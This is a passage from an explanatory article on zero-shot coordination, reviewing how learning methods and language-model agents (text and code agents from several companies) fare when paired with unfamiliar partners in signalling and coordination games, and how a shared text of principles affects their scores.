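| Test-time, wide | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |

No method scored close to what self-play agents score with their own partners. In the test-time layouts, the best score with unfamiliar partners was 23. These low scores are good evidence that the methods don't learn to form codes during play, but they don't show that the lack of a button caused the failure. Scores were also poor in the grounded layouts, where pressing the button would have solved the communication problem.

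Gessler and colleagues didn't test off-belief learning, but they expect it to do well where there is a button and to struggle where there isn't. Their reasoning is sound, because a level-1 agent would treat a partner's signals as random even after many correct deliveries.

A third type of layout has neither a button nor delivery feedback, but the informed cook's choice of ingredients reveals the recipe. On the simpler layout of this type, agents trained with wider starts averaged 112 with strangers. A level-1 agent would ignore the clue because it treats the choice of ingredients as random. A level-2 agent should be able to use it, since a level-1 cook who knows the recipe has good reason to put the right ingredients in the pot.

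### Too many conventions or too few

The number game allows a direct comparison of the two errors. Suppose Alice uses a random code and Bob has learned one of the 24 codes in training. If Bob trusts that code completely, he is right one time in four and scores an average of $-\frac{1}{2}$ per round.

| How Bob reads Alice's actions | Expected score over 16 rounds |
|---|---|
| By a code from his own training | −8 |
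| As random choices | 0 |
| By the code she has used so far | At least 13 |

Relying on too many conventions is worse here, but relying on none gives up much of what the pair could earn. How much it gives up depends on how long the agents play together and whether they find out what a signal meant. In a single round of Cat and Dog, revealing the animal is the best that strangers can do. Suppose instead that they play twice and Bob learns the animal after the first round. If Alice uses the same light code both times, Bob can stop in the first round for 0.5 and guess correctly in the second for 10. Their total is 10.5, compared with 10 for revealing the animal twice. Over ten rounds, the totals are 90.5 and 50.

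The learned code wins only if both designers expect a sender to be consistent. That expectation is also shared, but it is much weaker than a shared code and favours neither meaning of the light.

Designers can also detect too many conventions more easily than too few, because too many produce a gap between self-play and cross-play scores. An agent that never reads anything into its partner's actions shows no gap, since it does equally badly with everyone. In Hanabi, level 4 of off-belief learning has a larger gap than level 1 (0.34 points versus 0.07), yet it scores almost three points more in cross-play.

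## What designers may agree on in advance, and the test on language-model agents

Every method described so far depends on something the designers agreed on beforehand, such as a list of symmetries, a random starting policy or a habit of repeating successes. The label-free coordination game doesn't limit such agreements, so it also allows a hash with a shared seed. Treutlein and colleagues proposed a revised definition in 2021 to exclude the hash. Under it, designers may agree on high-level ideas for a learning rule, but not on labels or on implementation details such as random seeds, parameters or code. Each designer then writes their own program and uses it to train an agent on a randomly drawn game.

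Treutlein and colleagues give the definition in words, without a formula, because, as they admit, the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. They expect designers to have only general principles to rely on, since the designers can agree on so little and their rule has to work in many games.

### Four agreements near the boundary

"Prefer simple policies" is clearly an idea, but designers might measure simplicity differently. One might count lines of code, while another might compress a record of the agent's play and compare file sizes, and the two measures could rank tied policies differently. Agreeing on one exact measure would settle the tie but would amount to agreeing on code. The ideas that designers are allowed to share are perhaps too loose to help them.

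"Repeat what worked" leaves fewer choices open. Two programmers given only this instruction will probably write agents that behave alike in a game where the levers persist and all rewards are the same size. But the programmers could still differ over what counts as having worked. If two players match on a lever with a reward of 0.5 and know of another with a reward of 1, one may stay while the other switches.

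It is less clear whether designers may agree on a network architecture. "Give the agent a memory" is an idea, but "use two recurrent layers of 512 units" is close to a parameter. Such details sometimes affect which conventions agents learn. In the 2020 Hanabi experiment with shuffled colours, agents from different runs cooperated almost perfectly when they had the simplest networks, but not when they had more complicated ones. Designers could therefore have improved coordination by agreeing on a simple network, without naming any convention. In Yokai, however, varying such details made no meaningful difference.

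The hash that Treutlein and colleagues used is a network with a fixed seed, so the definition excludes it on three grounds. Designers could instead agree in words to write out each tied policy's play as a string of digits, apply the public standard SHA-256, and keep the policy with the largest result. They would share no seed, and every programming language already has the code, but the choice would be just as arbitrary. The practical obstacle is that SHA-256 gives an unrelated result if a single character changes, so a designer who separates the digits with commas would get a different ranking from one who uses spaces. They would therefore have to agree on the exact format, which is an implementation detail.

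Independent implementation therefore filters out agreements that depend on exact details, but not every arbitrary agreement. For example, the principle "if one player has an extra task, the other player makes the adjustment" is short, general and easy to program without sharing code. In the asymmetric lever game, both designers could use it to decide which player switches after a mismatch, which would raise the expected return from 1.5 to 2. The opposite principle would work equally well. The revised definition excludes shared seeds more reliably than it excludes arbitrary principles, so a designer still has to ask whether a stranger would have any reason to prefer a principle to its opposite.

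### Why testing across seeds is not enough

Most researchers test for arbitrary conventions by pairing agents from runs of the same program with different random seeds. The revised definition demands more. Write $\sigma_d$ for a learning rule carried out with implementation details $d$, which include the code, the settings and any hash seed. The usual test estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi, \rho \sim \sigma_d(G)}\left[\mathrm{XP}_G(\pi, \rho)\right]$$

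for one choice of $d$. Under the revised definition, each designer has their own details, so the relevant score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{d, d'}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \sigma_d(G),\, \rho \sim \sigma_{d'}(G)}\left[\mathrm{XP}_G(\pi, \rho)\right].$$

The first score can be high because the code biases every run towards the same convention. Treutlein and colleagues themselves used the weaker test, with one codebase and a shared hash seed.

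The stronger test needs a distribution for $d$, which nobody has specified. It would have to cover the programs that competent designers might write from the same rough description. Wolski and colleagues approximated this in Yokai with 22 versions of other-play, but one team wrote them all. A researcher can also get separate implementations by giving the same description to language models from several companies and having each write a program.

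### Language models as designers

Hayler and colleagues tested two kinds of language-model agent. A text agent receives a written description of the game, its own role and what has happened so far, and chooses one action at a time. A code agent receives only the game description and writes a joint policy as a Python program, with one function for each seat. The model's weights don't change in either case, so one answer takes the place of a training run. The prompts include an explanation of the scoring and an instruction to aim for a high score in cross-play. The prompt for code agents also includes a warning that incompatible conventions and arbitrary symmetry breaking often cause failures.

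The main experiments used nine games and five models released in November and December 2025: Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, Gemini 3 Pro from Google, Claude Opus 4.5 from Anthropic, GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, and DeepSeek V3.2.

- Cat and Dog is the signalling game in which showing the animal guarantees 5 points and a light signal earns 10 or loses 10.
- Ad Hoc Conventions repeats this problem for ten rounds, with a blue and a red lever instead of animals and a square and a circle instead of the light.
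- In a version with permuted signals, the sender presses one of two buttons without knowing which of them shows the square.
- Tiny Hanabi gives each player one of two cards. The players choose in turn among actions A, B and C, and the second player sees the first one's choice.
- Tiny Hanabi Fixed changes the payoffs so that two opposite codes are equally good.
- In Narrow Tunnel, two agents have to pass each other where there is room for only one.
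- In Brittle Bridge, two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long.
- The Matrix Game asks both players to find the same good cell in an 11-by-11 table of payoffs.
- Permuted Levers is a ten-round game with five equal levers, which each player sees under their own private numbering.

For text agents, Hayler and colleagues mostly paired two copies of the same model. Because of the cost, they paired different models only in Cat and Dog and two other games. They scored each code agent with three partners: the other half of its own program, half of another program by the same model, and half of a program by a different model. Pairing two programs by the same model resembles the usual test across seeds. Pairing different models comes closer to the revised definition, although all the models were given the same prompt and were probably trained on much of the same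 text.

### Two opposite codes in Cat and Dog

When language models played Cat and Dog as text agents, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75, about what blind guessing would score, while two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50. Gemini 3 Pro coordinated well with itself because it consistently used "on" for the cat, but this did not help it coordinate with other models.

In one failed game between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, Gemini had to tell its partner which animal it saw. Gemini wrote of the two codes that "There is no inherent reason to prefer one over the other", but reasoned that turning the light on usually stands for the first option, the cat. It then considered giving up points to show the animal, but preferred the chance of 10 points. GPT-5.2 saw the light and took it to mean dog, which it called "the natural convention". It didn't consider stopping for half a point.

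Hayler and colleagues also put each model in the same position 100 times. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral-14B (December 2025) and Qwen3-Max-Thinking (January 2026) turned on the light no matter which animal they saw, so the light carried no information. Two small models, Qwen3-14B (April 2025) and OLMo-3-32B-Think (November 2025), did best. As senders they showed the animal, and as receivers they stopped when they saw only the light.

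In another test, the prompt said that the partner was an identical copy of the model. A model with a stable idea of the natural code could then have used it to earn 10, but the copies did not share a code even though they had the same designer and weights. GPT-5.2 showed the animal about 5 per cent of the time, down from about 75 per cent, and otherwise turned on the light for both animals. Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think had shown a dog more than 95 per cent of the time, and this fell to about half.

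### More reasoning and newer models

Users can often set a model's reasoning effort, which is roughly how much it may write for itself before answering. For GPT-5 mini (August 2025), the average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 at low effort to 0.86 at high effort. Hayler and colleagues report that more reasoning made the smaller models more likely to assume a shared convention that didn't exist. They see the same trend in Grok 4.1 Fast, which scored 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at low, medium and high effort. But those scores have standard errors of nearly 1, so they show no clear trend.

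They also tested three models released in 2026. The table shows how often each model paid to show the animal when it was the sender. In nearly all other cases, the sender used the light.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning clearly helped Claude Opus 5 and probably helped Grok 4.5. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely showed the animal at any setting, although the older GPT-5.2 usually had. Gemini changed in the opposite direction. In a small set of games with four different partners, Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) scored exactly 5 as the sender every time, so it always showed the animal. A model's general ability therefore doesn't predict how it plays this game. The results for the newest models cover only Cat and Dog, so they don't show whether those models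 would do better in the other eight games.

### Programs that work only with their other half

The table shows the average scores for code agents across all five models. The averages for Permuted Levers are calculated from the scores that Hayler and colleagues list for each model.

| Game | Own program | Same model, separate programs | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 9.75 | 2.41 | −0.51 |
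| Ad Hoc Conventions | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| Ad Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | 73.40 | 54.76 | 51.21 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.48 | 7.40 | 6.48 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 9.87 | 9.53 | 9.53 |
| Brittle Bridge | −184.61 | −86.34 | −146.85 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −11.47 | −24.20 | −21.83 |
| Matrix Game | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Permuted Levers | 4.58 | 6.10 | 5.49 |

In Cat and Dog, nearly every program used a light code that its other half understood. When paired with programs by other models, these programs scored below zero on average, although the prompt had warned against this. In Ad Hoc Conventions, programs by different models averaged 25, half the score a pair gets by revealing the correct lever in every round.

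A test across seeds, here between separately written programs from the same model, can miss serious coordination failures. Gemini 3 Pro's programs for Cat and Dog scored 10.00 with their own other half, 10.00 with separately written Gemini programs, and −1.63 with programs by other models. GPT-5.2's scored 9.58, 9.54 and −3.03. These figures come from few programs, since each model wrote only six per game, which gave three pairs for the same-model score.

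The Matrix Game, by contrast, has many equally good cells and no principled way to choose one, so players succeed by sharing an arbitrary focal point. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the first row and column, while DeepSeek V3.2 chose the middle of the diagonal. Hayler and colleagues left this game out of their main analysis because it rewards the arbitrary conventions that zero-shot coordination is meant to avoid. The high average of 0.93 is therefore not evidence that the models can coordinate without such conventions.

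### Tunnels, bridges and the Waymo deadlock

Narrow Tunnel is based on a real incident. A video posted in July 2024 shows two Waymo robotaxis at a narrow passage, each waiting for the other to go first. Hayler and colleagues point out that such caution works well with assertive human drivers but leads to deadlock when both cars are cautious. The incident shows that a common designer doesn't help if the cars follow the same policy and nothing assigns them different roles. Both cars came from one company, so the deadlock didn't result from two designers choosing different conventions.

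In the game, two agents start at opposite ends of a five-tile tunnel, and the middle tile holds only one of them. They lose a point for every turn until they have swapped ends. A program can solve this by giving priority to either direction. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program in which the agent heading right waits, while GPT-5.2 wrote one in which that agent goes first. When these programs are paired, either both agents wait or both try to enter the middle tile and block each other. Claude's programs averaged −5 when the same program controlled both agents. When separately written Claude programs were paired, two of the three pairs failed, and the three pairs averaged −68.33.

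In Brittle Bridge, each turn also deducts one point, and a collapse deducts 1,000. Grok 4.1 Fast made the first player the leader and had the second wait. In the published example from GPT-5.2, each agent decides at random whether to enter until one gets onto the bridge alone.

| Model | Own program | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −9.00 | −172.53 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −10.00 | −120.70 |
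| GPT-5.2 | −12.84 | −24.48 |

GPT-5.2's programs gave up about three or four points when paired with their GPT-5.2 counterparts, but lost far less when paired with other models' programs. Treutlein and colleagues also recommended random choice for the asymmetric lever game. Its advantage is much larger here because a failure loses so many points.

### Repeating what worked with private labels

Permuted Levers tests whether separate designers would think of repeating a successful action. Both players earn 1 in each round they pull the same lever. Each player sees the partner's last choice, translated into that player's own numbering.

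The first round succeeds one time in five, and after that the players can repeat. If they mismatch, suppose they both choose among the three untouched levers. They then match one time in three, and a second mismatch leaves a single untouched lever that both can find. This plan earns on average

$$10 - \tfrac{4}{5} - \tfrac{4}{5} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \approx 8.67.$$

Choosing at random between the two levers already tried is the better choice in a two-round game, but here it would earn only about 8.4. If the designers could agree on which player follows the other, the pair would match in every round after the first and average 9.2. If both players follow or both stay put, they match only if they matched in the first round, and average 2.

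In their published reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 both say to repeat the successful lever after a match. Neither model had seen the other's program, so this is some evidence that the principle occurs to separate designers. The evidence is limited because it comes from two examples, and the models may have learned the habit from similar text. Repeating is also better than switching when there are five levers, so we can't tell from this game what the models would do with two levers, where the options tie.

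After a mismatch, DeepSeek's programs copied the partner's last choice. Claude's did so only if the partner's lever had a higher number than their own. But Claude's agents also started with their own lever 1, so after a mismatch both saw a higher number and swapped levers. Each then saw its partner on a lower number, so both stayed where they were and never matched. Claude's programs did better with separately written Claude programs, averaging 9.18, than with their own training partners, averaging 2.27. These scores are close to the averages expected when exactly one player follows the other (9.2) and when both behave alike (2).

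As text agents, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 6.08 and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 7.24, both more than a point below the plan above. Hayler and colleagues count both pairs as nearly free of coordination failures in this game, but their threshold for a failure is a total score of zero in ten rounds.

### Wording as a source of shared labels

A language model reads names such as "cat", "blue" and "A", which often have a familiar order. The strict zero-shot problem hides these names. Two models that read the same description can use the names to choose the same code from several equally good ones, much as two people can use a landmark to choose the same meeting place.

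In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, players can earn 8 safely by both choosing B, or 10 if the first player uses A and C to tell the second which card they hold. The two possible codes are equally good, so players who ignore labels have no basis for choosing one and earn 8 by playing B. Code agents from different models averaged 9.53 because most of them used the labels in the same way, matching A with card 1 and C with card 2.

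The original Tiny Hanabi has different payoffs, and only the reverse code, C for card 1 and A for card 2, always earns 10. Methods that use only the payoffs find this code without difficulty. GPT-5.2 also found it, but Claude Opus 4.5 used A for card 1 and B for card 2 and called that natural. Pairs of different models averaged 6.48, less than the 8 they could have earned by both choosing B.

Hayler and colleagues designed two games to isolate this conflict. In one, players can coordinate on a lever that pays 1.01 or on one marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff. In the other game, Alice knows which of four columns is active. She picks one of four rows, A to D, and Bob then tries to pick the active column. In each column, one row pays 1, another pays 1.01 and the other two pay nothing.

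| Active column | Row that pays 1 | Row that pays 1.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | B | D |
| 3 | C | A |
| 4 | D | C |

The obvious code, A for 1, B for 2 and so on, always earns 1, while another code always earns 1.01. If Alice uses one and Bob the other, Bob picks the wrong column every time and they earn nothing. "Choose the highest payoff" and "follow the obvious order" are both general principles that designers could state in a few words. Each would work if everyone used it, so the players need a further principle to choose between them. Under the strict zero-shot problem, only "choose the highest payoff" is available.

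Even where the payoffs don't favour either code, models can disagree about the order. In Cat and Dog, many code agents put "on" before "off" and matched it with the cat, although "off" comes first alphabetically. Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1, which matches "off" with the cat. In Ad Hoc Conventions, Grok 4.1 Fast paired the square with blue because the prompt listed them first, while Gemini 3 Pro sorted the names and paired the circle with blue. Translation can also reverse an alphabetical code, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

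Text agents made better use of meaning than code agents. In Hint-Guess, one player shows a card from their own hand to point to a card in the partner's hand. As text agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 (all from early 2026) and Grok 4.1 Fast nearly always chose the hint a person would choose, such as an identical card or the most similar one. People win about 75 per cent of the time, and the text agents did about as well or better. Code agents did poorly, mostly sorting the cards and matching them by position. Text agents occasionally used this method too. Claude once showed a card identical to the target, but Grok treated it as second in a sorted list and picked the second card in its own sorted hand.

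### A shared text of principles

To help language models coordinate, Hayler and colleagues add a coordination-friendly definition to the prompt, a short text of general principles that the designers agree on. In their hand-written version, they turn the prohibition on arbitrary co-adaptation into an instruction by telling agents to avoid arbitrary conventions. They also give agents two questions for recognising such conventions: whether an equivalent signalling code could replace the current one, and whether the players, if interchangeable, could swap roles.

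The table shows average scores for two copies of the same model as text agents, with and without the hand-written text.

| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, without | Grok 4.1 Fast, with | GPT-5.2, without | GPT-5.2, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | −0.75 | 5.00 | 4.50 | 5.00 |
| Ad Hoc Conventions | 95.80 | 50.00 | 82.71 | 50.00 |
| Ad Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | 82.01 | 49.64 | 76.95 | 49.91 |
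| Tiny Hanabi | 7.38 | 8.22 | 8.92 | 7.64 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 7.80 | 7.78 | 7.88 | 7.20 |
| Brittle Bridge | −149.69 | −15.86 | −13.00 | −13.72 |
| Narrow Tunnel | −5.58 | −5.94 | −8.92 | −8.38 |
| Matrix Game | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Permuted Levers | 6.08 | 6.28 | 7.24 | 6.88 |

In Cat and Dog, the text makes both models show the animal every time. It also works when different models are paired. With Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2, all 16 combinations of sender and receiver scored exactly 5. Without the text, scores ranged from −1 to 7 and averaged 3.3. Worked examples from three other games raised the average to 4.3 but did not change the range. Each combination played only five games, so the comparison between examples and no help is uncertain.

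The text seriously harms performance in the two versions of Ad Hoc Conventions. The receiver learns the correct lever after each round, so players can form a code during play, as in ten rounds of Cat and Dog, and earn 90.5 in total. With the text, both models instead reveal the lever nearly every time and earn about 50.

The first question is the likely reason. An equivalent code could replace any code, including one that the partner has just demonstrated, so the question rules out conventions formed at test time as well as arbitrary agreements made beforehand. A better text would rule out only codes that the partner has had no chance to observe.

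The fall from 95.80 to 50 slightly overstates the loss. Grok's original score is higher than the 90.5 that players can expect without a prior code, so its copies must often have used the same code from the first round. The version with permuted signals prevents this because no player knows in advance which button shows which signal. Grok's fall from 82.01 to 49.64 in that version is therefore a better measure of the loss.

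Hayler and colleagues report that the text reduced coordination failures in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. These counts include both versions of Ad Hoc Conventions, because a pair fails there only if it scores 49.5 or less, so a drop from 95 to 50 doesn't count as a failure. In Brittle Bridge, the text stopped Grok's agents from collapsing the bridge, but their failure rate rose from 14 to 30 per cent because each waited for the other to go first.

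For code agents, the text clearly helped only in Cat and Dog and in the game with the red arrow. Between different models, it raised the average in Cat and Dog from −0.51 to 4.46 but lowered the average in Tiny Hanabi Fixed from 9.53 to 7.10. In that game, it discouraged the alphabetical code that the models had in common, but not all of them moved to the safe option worth 8.

### Finding the principles by search

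Hayler and colleagues also used a program to search for a better text. The search started with five one-sentence texts and ran for 20 rounds. In each round, GPT-5.4 edited one of the surviving texts. Grok 4.1 Fast then wrote programs for Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge, and a language-model critic revised them to comply with the edited text. The revised programs then played one another. A text survived if no other text did at least as well in both games and better in at least one.

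The winning text is a single sentence instructing agents to prefer actions that make sense under several plausible interpretations by the partner, and to avoid those that work only if the partner guesses one unstated reason. As a text agent, Grok 4.1 Fast did better with this sentence than with the hand-written version, although the search had used only code. The gains were modest when programs by different models played together.

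The search could have found a hidden convention. An instruction to sort all names alphabetically and match them in order might have scored well in Cat and Dog, because the programs in the search all came from one model. The sentence it found contains no such convention. Anyone can confirm this by reading it, which a designer can't do with the weights of a hash network.

The revised definition allows high-level ideas such as a text of principles. But all the agents in these tests received the same text word for word, and language models can react strongly to small changes in wording. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light in Cat and Dog, the GPT models showed the animal more often and Qwen3-14B less often. Exact wording may therefore work like code for a language model. A test that followed the revised definition would have each designer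 write the principles in their own words.

### Language models in Hanabi

Hayler and colleagues also paired different text agents in a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. The text agents scored much lower than the 7.7 out of 9 that agents trained with high entropy had reached, and neither text of principles helped.

One game ended because the players disagreed about what a hint implied. Gemini 3 Pro named the rank 1 to point out a red 1 that GPT-5.2 could play. The hint also touched a yellow 1, which was useless because the team had already played one. GPT-5.2 followed the good touch principle, a convention among experienced human players that hints should touch only useful cards, but Gemini 3 Pro did not. GPT-5.2 therefore assumed both cards were useful and played the older one, the yellow 1, which lost the game with a score of 0.

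A larger study, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), reached a more optimistic conclusion. It tested 17 language models in full Hanabi with two to five players. The best, including o3, Grok 3 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all from 2025, averaged roughly 15 to 18 points out of 25. The researchers then put one Grok 3 Mini agent in teams whose other members were all o4-mini agents (April 2025). These mixed teams scored between the averages for teams of only o4-mini (11.3) and only Grok 3 Mini (14.9). Ramesh and colleagues contrast this with agents trained by reinforcement learning, which do much worse in mixed teams than with the partners they trained with.

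This is weak evidence that language models avoid incompatible conventions. It covers one pair of models, and Ramesh and colleagues call it preliminary. Teams that lost all their lives kept their points, so a misunderstood hint could lower the score much less than under the published rules. Agents that mostly act on the literal content of hints would also show no gap, and they would score modestly with any partner.

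The prompt affected play as well. With a minimal prompt, o4-mini discarded cards only when the team had no information tokens left. It discarded more often when the prompt added strategy advice and a list of what each card could be. Two firms that used the same model but wrote their own prompts might therefore get agents that play differently. Models also differed when given identical instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took risks until it had lost two lives, while Grok 3 Mini consistently avoided losing any.

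People can also read too much into a hint. *The Convention Gap* analyses more than 2,000 games of Hanabi in which people played with one of three programs. Two of the programs chose hints according to what they intended the person to do, and the third, called Outer, did not. With all three, the cards people played would have failed about 40 per cent of the time if the hints had carried only their literal meaning. The actual failure rate was 34.4 per cent with Outer and as low as 14.4 per cent with one of the other two.
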